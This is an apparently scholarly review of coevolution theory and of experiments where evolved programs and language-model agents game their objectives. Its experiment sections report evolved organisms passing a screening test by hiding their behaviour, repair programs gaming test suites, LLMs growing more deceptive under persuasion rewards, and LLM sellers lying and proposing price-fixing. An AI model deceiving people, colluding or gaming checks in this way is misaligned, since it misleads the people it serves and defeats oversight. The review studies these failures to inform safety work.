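In ordinary search, each candidate has one fixed score. For this kind of search, David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem states that any two methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. The theorem assumes that the search space is finite and that methods never test the same candidate twice (Yang, 2012, *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch*).

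However, Wolpert and Macready (2005) proved in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that when players train together to produce a champion for a later contest, some methods do better than others even on average over all possible problems.

Suppose candidates A and B can each play the same two opponents, and all 16 possible patterns of wins and losses are equally likely. The designer can run only two test games and wants a champion that beats both opponents. One method plays A against both opponents, then chooses A if it won twice and B otherwise. It finds such a champion in 7 of the 16 cases. A second method plays each candidate against the first opponent and chooses one that won. It succeeds in 6 cases. The first method does better because its tests give more information about whether the chosen candidate beats both opponents, which depends partly on games that were not played.

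Wolpert and Macready also showed that the original theorem still holds for the kind of coevolution typical in biology, where there is no champion. Service and Tauritz (2009), in *Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution*, later gave an explicit algorithm that, in a relaxed version of the problem, does better on average than all traditional multi-objective methods. These averages cover every possible payoff table, including a vast number with no pattern, so a designer can learn little from them about how long a method will take on a particular game.

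### How long the search takes

Runtime analysis addresses that question by taking one algorithm and one kind of game, and proving how many interactions the algorithm needs before its population contains a solution. Lehre (2024), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, gives the first such analysis for competing populations, in work first presented in 2022. The algorithm is the Pairwise Dominance CoEA, or PDCoEA. It keeps λ "predators" and λ "prey", each a string of n bits, and starts with random strings. To make each new predator and prey, the algorithm:

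1. draws two predator–prey pairs at random, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂);
2. keeps the first pair if it dominates the second, and otherwise keeps the second;
3. flips each bit in the pair it kept with probability χ/n, so that an average of χ bits change in each string.

It repeats these steps λ times to fill the next generation. If g(x, y) is the predator's payoff, which the prey wants to keep low, the first pair dominates the second when

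g(x₁, y₂) ≥ g(x₁, y₁) ≥ g(x₂, y₁).

Neither member of the first pair would gain by switching to its counterpart in the second. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, restricted to the four strategies drawn.

Lehre analysed the algorithm on a game called Bilinear, in which only the number of 1s in each string matters. If the predator has X of them and the prey has Y, the predator's payoff is, apart from a constant,

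(X − βn)(Y − αn),

where α and β are numbers between 0 and 1. The predator wants the two brackets to have the same sign and the prey wants them to have opposite signs, much as in the coin game. The equilibrium is at X = βn and Y = αn. Dominance is intransitive here, and Lehre gives four pairs that dominate one another in a circle.

The theorem covers games in which α is above 4/5 and β is small. About half the bits in a random string are 1s, so at first the predators have too many 1s and the prey too few. Both sides gain by losing 1s at this stage. Once enough predators have fewer than βn 1s, the prey gain by adding 1s and climb towards αn.

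Lehre's proof divides this route into levels. Whenever a fixed share of the pairs has reached one level, the algorithm has some chance of producing a pair on the next, and pairs on the next level then multiply by a factor above 1 on average. A large population makes it unlikely that chance will reverse this growth. PDCoEA therefore gets within any fixed fraction of the equilibrium in time of order λ³n, and the probability that it takes r times as long is at most about 1/r.

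The proof requires a mutation rate χ below ½ ln(42/41), or about 0.012, so mutation changes fewer than one string in 80. It also requires at least 2,000 ln n members in each population, or about 9,200 for strings of 100 bits. The algorithm seems less restricted than the proof, because in Lehre's trials it found the exact equilibrium for any α and β when suitably tuned.

If the mutation parameter χ is above ln 2 (about 0.69), PDCoEA almost certainly needs time exponential in n on any game that doesn't have too many solutions. On average, selection picks any one string fewer than twice per generation, and each copy escapes mutation with probability about e^(−χ), which is then less than one half. Even a perfect string therefore leaves fewer than one exact copy on average. Neither theorem applies when χ is between 0.012 and 0.69.

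### Games with only a winner and a loser

Bilinear has graded payoffs, so selection can detect small improvements, but many contests have only a winner and a loser. Lehre and Lin (2025), in *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-evolutionary Algorithms*, studied a simple example called DIAGONAL, inspired by early work that coevolved sorting networks with test cases. A design x passes a test y if x has at least as many 1s as y. The solution pairs the hardest test, which is all 1s, with the only design that passes it, which is also all 1s.

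They proved that two algorithms that keep a single design and a single test almost certainly need exponential time. One flips a single bit at each step, and the other can flip several. A string with many 1s is more likely to lose a 1 by mutation than to gain one, and a pass or fail result is too weak a signal to make up for this. The failure is specific to the game, since *Runtime Analysis of a Co-Evolutionary Algorithm* (Hevia Fajardo, Lehre and Lin, 2023) had shown that the single-bit algorithm solves some versions of Bilinear in expected polynomial time.

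With a large population and a low enough mutation rate, PDCoEA solves DIAGONAL in time of order λn(λ² + n²) with high probability. Lehre and Lin describe this as the first provable coevolutionary arms race on a problem of this kind. However, the theorem assumes that every string starts with exactly n/2 1s. It also assumes that a constant share of the tests always has the number of 1s that the population has currently reached, and they leave open the case where this second assumption fails.

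In experiments with the mutation rate χ set to 0.3 and the best population sizes, PDCoEA needed an average of about 120,000 evaluations for 100-bit strings and 2.7 million for 1,000-bit strings. It became inefficient when χ was above about 0.5.

An earlier paper, *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024), showed that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm gets trapped on DIAGONAL, while a coevolutionary version that makes many offspring at each step succeeds. The proof requires the number of offspring to grow faster than n⁴, though in experiments a number proportional to n seemed to be enough.

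### Random opponents are not enough

These results favour large and varied populations, but variety alone isn't enough. In their paper on diverse and challenging opponents, Benford and Lehre study Reciprocal LeadingOnes, a game with n stages. At each stage, one player, the challenger, sets one of two problems and the other player answers it. The players swap roles only if the answer is wrong. Whoever is the challenger at the end loses, so the loser is the last player to answer wrongly, or the first challenger if every answer is correct. A perfect player has to know the answers to all 2n problems, but a match includes only n of them.

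Benford and Lehre proved that an evolutionary algorithm that tests its players only against uniformly random opponents almost certainly needs exponential time to find a perfect player. If a player already answers correctly in the last 20 stages, a random opponent, which gets each answer right half the time, makes no mistake in those stages only about once in a million matches. The player wins every other match regardless of what happened earlier, so the results contain almost no information about the earlier stages.

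Opponents that improve with the player keep those stages relevant. Benford and Lehre analysed an algorithm called Tournament UMDA, which stores the probability of each move in each position instead of individual players. It samples two players from these probabilities, has them play, and records the winner. After many matches, it sets each probability to the move's frequency among the winners. It also nudges unsettled probabilities back towards an even split to keep chance from fixing them before they matter.

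With suitable settings, this algorithm finds a perfect player within order n² log³ n matches with high probability, and it needs at least order n² log n. The general theorem in their 2024 paper, which covers every game where both players have the same moves in each position, gave a weaker upper bound of order n⁵ log² n for this game. In experiments on the game, the nudge cut the average number of matches from 106,000 to 55,300.

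### How long the population stays there

A runtime theorem covers only the search for the first solution, which mutation could destroy in the next generation. Benford and Lehre (2025) therefore ask when a population keeps an equilibrium it has found, in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*.

With λ predators and λ prey, there are λ² possible pairs. Suppose that at least a share γ of them is at the equilibrium, and let T be the first later generation in which the share is γ or less. The algorithm is γ-stable if there is some δ > 0, the same for every population size, such that

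P(T ≤ e^(δλ)) ≤ e^(−δλ).

If δ were 0.01, populations of 1,000 would keep the equilibrium for about 22,000 generations, with at most a 1 in 22,000 chance of losing it sooner. Populations of 2,000 would keep it for about 485 million generations. Except in trivial cases, no algorithm of this type can make this time grow faster than exponentially with population size.

The amount of mutation that an algorithm can tolerate depends on how strongly it selects. Let q be the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged. Suppose a share a of the predators and a share b of the prey are at the equilibrium, so that ab = γ. Let s(a, b) be a lower bound on the probability that selection picks an equilibrium predator, and t(a, b) the same for prey. After selection and mutation, the expected share of equilibrium pairs is roughly at least q × s × t. The algorithm is γ-stable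 if this exceeds γ however the share is split between predators and prey, which means that

q > max γ / [s(a, γ/a) × t(a, γ/a)],

where the maximum is over all a from γ to 1.

For PDCoEA, the bound s is easy to work out if the game has a single strict equilibrium, one in which a player who changes alone always loses by it. If both predators drawn are equilibrium predators, which has probability a², selection is certain to keep one. If exactly one is, which has probability 2a(1 − a), selection is certain to keep it when the first prey drawn is also at the equilibrium. Therefore

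s(a, b) = a² + 2ab(1 − a),

and t is the same with a and b exchanged. The worst case is an even split, a = b = √γ, and the condition becomes

q > 1/(3√γ − 2γ)².

Suppose three quarters of the predators and three quarters of the prey are at the equilibrium, so γ is 9/16. Selection raises each share from 75 per cent to at least 84.4 per cent. Mutation can then alter up to one string in nine before the shares fall back to 75 per cent. A pair must therefore survive mutation unchanged with probability above 8/9 × 8/9 = 64/81, or about 79 per cent. For long strings with independent bit flips, this allows a mutation rate χ of up to about 0.12. If the game is also zero-sum, a better bound lowers the required probability to about 72 per cent.

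PDCoEA tolerates the most mutation at this share. If at most half of each population is at the equilibrium, the formula requires q to exceed 1, which is impossible. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a newly discovered equilibrium will spread from a single pair. Benford and Lehre found that it does spread in some games. They leave it to future work to design an algorithm that guarantees this more generally.

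Without the zero-sum condition, the formula is exact. In some constructed games, PDCoEA is not γ-stable if q is any lower, at least for standard kinds of mutation and long enough strings. With q that low and γ up to 9/16, the equilibrium soon almost disappears from the population.

Other instability results apply to every selection method. If q is below γ, no method can make the algorithm γ-stable, because too few copies of the equilibrium pair would survive mutation even if selection picked it every time. If selection chooses each parent from k randomly drawn candidates, the equilibrium almost disappears when q is below 1/k². PDCoEA draws two candidates, so its limit is 1/4. With independent bit flips, this is the same as Lehre's limit of ln 2 on the mutation rate.

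Experiments on three zero-sum games agreed with the theory. The boundary between stable and unstable settings always fell between the proven limits, and its position varied by game. The researchers used populations of 10,000 and changed the games where necessary to give each a single strict equilibrium. Each run lasted 400,000 payoff evaluations, or at most 40 generations, so these tests could detect only rapid loss of the equilibrium.

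An algorithm that both finds an equilibrium and keeps it has limited regret, which is the amount the players could have gained by using the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If an algorithm finds the equilibrium of a zero-sum game within an expected time τ from any starting population, and is γ-stable, its average regret per round eventually falls to at most τe^(−cλ) for some constant c. This is because the algorithm rarely loses the equilibrium and soon finds it again when it does. But the theorems on Bilinear and DIAGONAL don't provide such a τ, because they don't cover every starting population.

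### No rule works for every game

*An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2023) proves that, in some games, no learning rule from a broad class converges to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. The class contains every deterministic rule that moves the players continuously from their current mixed strategies to the next ones, including the replicator dynamics.

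The topological proof uses a game whose equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of mixed strategies has no hole. A continuous rule can't draw the whole space into the loop, for a similar reason that you can't shrink a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it. This game is a special case, since a small change to its payoffs would break the loop. However, the researchers also proved a version for approximate equilibria, and a randomly chosen game has a positive chance of being one where it holds.

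This doesn't contradict the positive results, which concern randomised algorithms on particular games. Zero-sum games also avoid the loop problem, because their equilibria form a convex set, which has no hole. Outside these classes, a designer can't assume that an equilibrium predicts what the players will eventually do, even if it has all the properties the designer wants.

### Which behaviour the theorems preserve

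The four-move game has exactly one strict equilibrium, in which both players choose F. The retention theorem shows that PDCoEA will keep F in the majority for a time exponential in the population size if three quarters of each population play F and mutation changes fewer than about a fifth of the selected pairs. Banning F leaves rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium is a mixture. The theorem doesn't apply to that game because no single pair of moves is an equilibrium, so in this example the only move it guarantees will be kept is the one that the ban removes.

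The theorems don't constrain behaviour that doesn't affect the payoff. Suppose F has a harmful copy that always scores the same, as rock has in R′. Neither version alone is a strict equilibrium, because a player can switch between them without lowering its score. Benford and Lehre have a version of their theorem for such sets of equally good strategies. It requires less mutation, with at least 92 per cent of pairs surviving unchanged even at the most favourable share. The population then stays within the set, but the harmful version could make up any proportion of the population.

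The runtime and retention theorems also assume that the available strategies are fixed in advance. In Lehre's games, mutation can turn one string of n bits into another but can't make it longer or add a new kind of move, so the proofs don't cover populations that evolve new moves.

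## What have evolved and self-play systems done with the objectives they were given?

Experiments have covered much richer settings than the runtime theorems, from self-copying programs to language models that run competing businesses. These experiments can't prove that a behaviour will never appear, but they can show which parts of a guarantee fail in practice and which sometimes hold.

### Early surprises

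In Thomas Ray's Tierra, described in 1991, the original program contained all the instructions it needed to copy itself. The parasites that evolved were much shorter because they lacked the copying instructions and ran those of neighbouring programs instead. An analysis based on the original program would have assumed that each program did its own copying, so the persistence link failed when parasites evolved.

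Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms in a system called Avida from evolving to replicate faster. He screened them in a separate test, but they evolved to recognise its inputs and passed by not replicating. Ofria then drew the inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment, so that the organisms could no longer recognise the test. Replication rates kept rising, because certain tasks sped up replication and some organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. This third rule acted directly on the behaviour he wanted to prevent, instead of on behaviour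 in a separate test.

Other systems interfered with the scoring itself. GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolution, scores candidates by the number of tests they pass. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some target files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and its rivals then all received perfect scores. The expression link failed in both cases because a program could score well without working.

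The forbidden move F also has a close counterpart in a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by placing a piece extremely far away on its first turn. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the piece, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. The rules allowed the move and the score counted a forfeit as a win, so expression failed here too.

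A well-chosen zero-sum score doesn't prevent such surprises. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used self-play to train teams of simulated hiders and seekers. The hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and the seekers received the negative of that score. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. When the hiders locked the ramps in place, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The reward measured hiding and seeking correctly, but the game contained a move that its designers hadn't expected, so a proof about the game they had in mind would not have continued to hold once the seekers found that move.

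These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and selected 32 from 90 submissions, so the collection excludes uneventful experiments. Many of the failures were also easy to fix once someone had watched the behaviour. GenProg, for instance, eventually produced working repairs after its users changed the score or banned certain actions.

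### Programs that evolve to crash one another

The aim of Core War, a programming game from 1984, is to crash the opponent. Programs called warriors share one block of simulated memory, typically 8,000 cells, and any warrior can overwrite any cell. A warrior can destroy an opponent by placing an invalid instruction where the opponent will try to run it. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and mutate warriors.

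In a battle between N warriors over T time steps, warrior i receives the fitness

Σₜ (N/T) × aᵢ(t) / Σⱼ aⱼ(t),

where aᵢ(t) is 1 if the warrior is still running at step t and 0 if it isn't. The surviving warriors therefore share N/T points equally at each step. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. The two scores add up to 2 as long as at least one warrior is running, so subtracting 1 from each gives a zero-sum game. The expression link holds here, because the researchers wanted warriors that survive and destroy their rivals, and the formula rewards exactly that.

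Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Before evolution, a single program from the language model defeated only 1.7 per cent of the human programs on average. The evolved warriors did much better as a group, and 96.3 per cent of the human programs lost to or drew with at least one of them. But a single evolved warrior defeated or drew with only 27.9 per cent on average. Selection had produced specialists that did well against the opponent that determined their fitness and poorly against most others.

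The main method, Digital Red Queen, instead runs in rounds. Each round evolves a new warrior to fight all the earlier winners together, and the earlier winners don't change. Within a round, the algorithm sorts candidates by how many threads they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best candidate of each kind. The search did significantly worse when it kept only one best candidate overall.

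Over 96 runs with different starting programs, the warriors became steadily better against human programs they hadn't met in training. One evolved warrior defeated 80 per cent of the human programs and drew with another 4 per cent. Intransitivity also fell when each new warrior faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one, with 77 per cent fewer cycles in which warrior A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

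Warriors from different runs also became more alike in behaviour, while their code stayed as varied. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary for general readers, compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately. But the effect was weak. It appeared only in statistics over many runs, and the researchers' fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

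Kumar and colleagues also represent each warrior's behaviour narrowly, by its list of scores against the human programs, so two warriors with the same list could win in quite different ways. The experiment is therefore good evidence that competition against a varied history makes performance more predictable. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because selection on scores doesn't favour one way of winning over another that scores the same. The selection link held in the limited sense that the warriors improved at what the formula rewards, but nobody has proved that the method reaches an equilibrium.

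### Winning over an audience

Designers who train a model to persuade people usually also want it to be truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when the reward counts only persuasion. They trained two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

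The model wrote competing messages about the same subject, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. In the simpler version of the training, the model learned to imitate the winning messages. In the second version, which the table covers, it also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the messages. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, in percentage points above 50 per cent. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that a separate model, GPT-4o, flagged for each problem.

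| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Populist language | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Populist language | 23.0 | 25.0 |
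| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention a watch case's material, while the trained model described it as "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source.

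The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look larger. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama trained on the audience's thoughts gained 5.9 points in sales, and its 14.0 per cent rise in deception amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The abstract's election figures come from two different models. In the largest effect, which does come from a single model and method, Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media nearly tripled as its win rate rose by 7.5 points.

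All the models had instructions to be truthful. The sales prompt, for example, included an instruction to keep the pitch true to the description. Deception still rose, although more than 97 per cent of sales pitches passed the check after training. El and Zou didn't test models without the instructions, so their results can't show how much difference the instructions made.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in persuasion were about as large as before or larger. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 per cent on average, and populist language by 19 per cent. But the average change in election disinformation was zero, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6 per cent.

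The gain in persuasion, at least, carried over to real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product description in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. The comparisons didn't test whether they would have liked an equally polished but accurate description as much.

The expression link failed in this experiment because truthfulness was in the instructions but not in the reward. An audience that can't check a claim may reward an invented detail, much as the payoff in rock-paper-scissors can reward the harmful move R′. But Llama's social media posts became more popular even though they contained fewer invented numbers, so winning didn't always require more deception. Training made only one pass through the examples, and longer competition could have changed the rates in either direction.

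### Bidders that rewrite their own strategies

Agents can also adapt by rewriting the instructions they follow, without any change to the underlying model. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models that competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder knew its own true costs and abilities, but the client saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that compared the bidders' statements with the facts. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and revised its strategy.

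The revision made the agents win much more often. When the instructions neither allowed nor prohibited deception, win rates rose from between 2 and 10 per cent, depending on the model, to between 20 and 48 per cent. Deception also became more common. GPT-5, for example, made deceptive statements in 64 per cent of its turns before the revision and 78 per cent after it.

The experiment doesn't establish that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", as the paper describes it. In biology, the term means a strategy that no rare alternative can invade. Each agent revised its strategy only once, and there was no population in which honest bidders could try to displace deceptive ones. Before any revision, 84 to 94 per cent of sessions already contained at least one falsehood. The revision therefore increased an existing behaviour, which the objective of winning the contract had never excluded.

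Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour honest strategies when they revised. This reduced the share of turns in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made deceptive statements to about 40 per cent, and the model still won every contract. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 made more than five separate deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised freely. Strategies evolved for honesty also transferred less well to new scenarios. Qwen3-Max won 67 per cent of nine unfamiliar contracts with such a strategy, and all of them with one evolved for deception.

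### A year of competing vending machines

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined a longer contest, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several language models, usually four, each run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The models share customers, set their own prices and can email one another. Each model's score is its own profit, but the designers didn't train the models on the results. The instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception or price-fixing.

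The researchers classified 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years with 13 models. They counted 12.6 per cent as misaligned, meaning they contained false factual claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 told a competitor that several operators were discussing common prices and asked it to join them at $2.50 for ordinary items and $3.00 for water. Judges from two other model families gave overall rates of 11.5 and 10.4 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge model.

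Much of this may have been error. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and the main judge found no explicit intention to deceive in the available summaries of the reasoning behind them. The agent could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against its bank records, and in 73 per cent of cases it had read those records within the previous simulated day. But the reasoning behind 69 emails that looked harmless showed knowing misrepresentation. The summaries don't include all of a model's reasoning, so both counts could miss deliberate deception.

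The odds of an agent sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same competitor. They were 1.58 times as high when its stock was low, though this effect was weaker with the other judges. Misaligned emails became less common over the year, and more capable models didn't send them at consistently higher rates. The profit score left room for lies and price-fixing, but nobody copied or trained the more profitable agents, so the data can't show whether selection would have favoured these behaviours.

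Harmful behaviour isn't always more profitable, either. *MemeEconomy* (2026) had ten models choose which content to trade in a simulated market for images and text. When the instructions presented success as a matter of survival, the share of harmful choices rose for every model, by 14.8 percentage points on average. But agents that chose ethically earned more, both alone and in tournaments. The agents had overestimated the value of harmful content, and they chose it from the beginning rather than learning to over the rounds. The solution link looks sound here because the most profitable behaviour was also the safer one, but the agents didn't reach that behaviour.

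### When competition gives predictable prices

Competition can also produce the outcome economic theory predicts. In the simplest model of price competition, two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Each can gain by slightly undercutting the other until the price is close to cost, and that price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms in this market, in all 28 possible pairings. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairings had settled at competitive prices.

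Mathematicians have proved part of this result for some of these algorithms. The theorem covers learners with no swap regret, meaning that in the long run they couldn't have done better by replacing every use of one price with another. If prices come in fixed steps, two such learners must end up with average profits of at most one step. The solution and selection links hold because low profits are a property of the equilibria and the learning rule provably leads to those equilibria. The expression link also holds if the designer wants low prices, even though each seller's objective is profit.

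The guarantee depends on the learning rule. Two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried only a few times, kept their prices near the maximum. Convergence can also be slow. Pairs of algorithms that could calculate what every possible price would have earned settled within 10,000 rounds, but pairs that learned only from the prices they had tried took a median of 600,000 rounds, or more than 1,600 years at one price change a day.

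Language models given the same profit objective priced differently depending on the information they received and how they set prices. Agents that saw a raw record of recent rounds, including their rival's prices, and chose a new price every round could keep prices well above the competitive level. Agents that saw a summary of past results and chose a probability for each price every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they played one another. A designer who examined only the objective and the model would therefore miss much of what determined the price.

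This is possible partly because repeated markets have many equilibria. If sellers care enough about the future, the threat of a price war can keep prices near the monopoly level, but competitive prices can also be an equilibrium. The objective alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the sellers reach.

### Equal profits from different behaviour

Profits don't show how the sellers would react to a price cut. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested this by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a round, and comparing the other seller's response with what it did in the original. The two markets used the same random numbers, so any systematic difference came from the cut.

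Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to set prices in a market where a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. In self-play, the model learned to charge about half a unit above cost, close to the equilibrium markup of 0.47, but it ignored its rival's price cuts. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, as if changing the currency, the equilibrium markup rose to 4.7 units and the model still added about half a unit. Selection had produced the right price but not a rule for finding it in other conditions, so the equilibrium behaviour did not persist after a change that left the economics of the game the same.

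The researchers also trained the model against two kinds of fixed rival. One copied the model's last price, so it soon matched any price cut. Against this rival, the model learned to keep its price high but never to respond to a rival's cut. The other rival undercut the model, which learned to match its cuts. When each trained model played a copy of itself, both pairs earned about 96 per cent of the extra profit available to a cartel, but only the second pair could enforce the high price. In four of nine training runs, matching made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable for the seller that tried it.

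A monitor that recorded only prices and profits would have put both pairs in the same category, but one pair would have kept its price high while a cheaper competitor took its customers, and the other would have cut its price too. This is a measured example of how conduct can differ from what a score shows, although it comes from small models in a market with two sellers.

An archive of past opponents reduced cycles in Core War and can also help agents finish closer to equilibrium. In *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents revise written strategies while their opponents did the same. Their method tests each proposed revision and the current strategy against the same past opponents, with the same random events, and adopts the revision only if it earns enough extra profit. In a market where firms choose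 how much to produce, one measure of strategy has an equilibrium value of 1. Agents that used the test finished at 0.89, while those that revised without it finished at 0.52.

The agents also accepted far fewer changes under the test. Many revisions that look like improvements may only work against current opponents, and a designer who wants predictable behaviour has reason to reject them. But the test measures only profit, so a harmful revision that earned enough would pass.

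### Evolution without a fitness function

If objectives fail so often at the expression link, a designer might try to build a system without an objective. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which no fitness function scores the agents. An agent survives if it can meet the demands and resource limits of its simulated world. One of these demands is genome maintenance, which equals 0.005 × L^1.5 for a genome of length L, so a genome four times as long takes eight times as much to maintain.

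A controller also tightens or relaxes the limits to keep between 70 and 90 per cent of the agents viable. The system stores varied genomes in an archive, and when the population becomes too uniform, it replaces some of the dominant lines with archived genomes.

Sharma ran the system 12 times, for 10,000 generations each. In seven runs, the population stayed active, meaning that typically at least a tenth of the changes to its genomes lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 30 to 83 per cent. Removing either the controller or the archive raised the failure rate from 42 per cent to over 90 per cent.

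Activity didn't lead to open-ended evolution. In every successful run, the complexity of the agents levelled off within the same narrow range. Sharma then let agents change their surroundings by releasing a chemical, in ten runs of 50,000 generations. In ten control runs, agents incurred the penalty for releasing the chemical, but no chemical appeared. The agents' behaviour was equally complex in both groups. A later version that also protects new species from competition has shown some differences, but only in two short runs.

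Sharma removed the fitness function but still influenced evolution by choosing the costs, the range of viability and the point at which archived genomes return. The system also compares survivors by energy efficiency, success in gathering resources and stability of interactions. These comparisons favour some agents over others, even though the system never combines the measures into one score.

Without an objective, the expression and solution links have no score or optimum to refer to. A designer could still prove that hard limits hold, for example that no agent exceeds its resource allowance, as long as the program enforces them correctly. Such a proof would cover every genome that mutation could produce, but not what agents do within the allowance. Sharma's experiments measured activity, complexity and diversity, but did not test whether any particular conduct stayed within bounds.

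## Why may a proof about a fitness function fail in open-ended evolution?

The guarantees described so far depend on the premises that strategies come from a fixed list, payoffs stay the same, the designer knows the variation operator, the tests cover the behaviour that matters, and the process has enough time to approach its limit. A designer can often check these premises before evolution starts, but open-ended evolution can violate every one of them.

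Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, contrast evolution with ordinary machine learning on this point. Exploration in machine learning searches a space of fixed size, while evolutionary expansion makes the space larger. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents, and they use a more formal definition. Suppose an observer watches a system until time t and then stops learning. Let L(t, s) be the average error of the observer's predictions about what the system produces at time s. The system is novel if, for any t < s, there is a later time u with

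L(t, u) > L(t, s).

A system is learnable if an observer's error always falls when they watch for longer, so that L(s, u) < L(t, u) whenever t < s < u. A designer who proves a theorem at time t and never revises it is in much the same position as an observer who stops watching at time t.

### A move that the rule does not name

Suppose the designer fines a player 2 points for each use of the forbidden move F and gives those points to the opponent. The fine is above the 1-point threshold, so no equilibrium includes F and selection eliminates it.

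The variation operator then produces a new move, G. If F crashed the opponent's program by overwriting its code, G might crash it by filling up its memory. G beats every other move by at least a point and draws with itself. The rule doesn't cover G, so players aren't fined for using it. As with F before the fine, the only equilibrium is for both players to always play G.

Selection gets there quickly. Once F has died out, the fraction g of the population that plays G changes at the rate

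dg/dt = g(1 − g).

If one player in a million plays G at the start, half the population plays it after about 14 units of time, and 99 per cent after about 18. In one unit, a type that scores a point above average multiplies its share by about 2.7.

The theorem about the fine is still true of the four-move game. Its conclusion also holds in the new game, where no equilibrium includes F. A designer who monitored only F would see it disappear as predicted while G crashed everyone's programs.

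The designer could instead penalise any move that crashes an opponent. This would cover G only if the crash detector worked on a kind of crash it had never been exposed to.

The list of strategies can grow even when the scoring rule stays fixed. Packard and colleagues describe Hash Chemistry, a simulated chemistry in which one fixed formula assigns a fitness to every entity, including clumps of neighbouring entities. When clumps form, the number of possible entities jumps. Ten kinds of element give ten single entities but 2,002 different clumps of five, even ignoring arrangement.

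### Payoffs that change when newcomers arrive

A harmless new move can also bring F back. Suppose a new move, H, never crashes its opponent and beats rock, paper and scissors by a point. A program that plays H takes longer to rebuild after a crash, so F wins 3 points against it instead of 1. F still gains a point after the 2-point fine.

The ordinary moves now beat F, F beats H, and H beats the ordinary moves, as in a larger game of rock-paper-scissors. In the only equilibrium, players choose F a third of the time, H a third of the time, and rock, paper and scissors a ninth of the time each. The fine and F's score against every old move haven't changed, but the fine was large enough to keep players from choosing F only when they were limited to the old moves.

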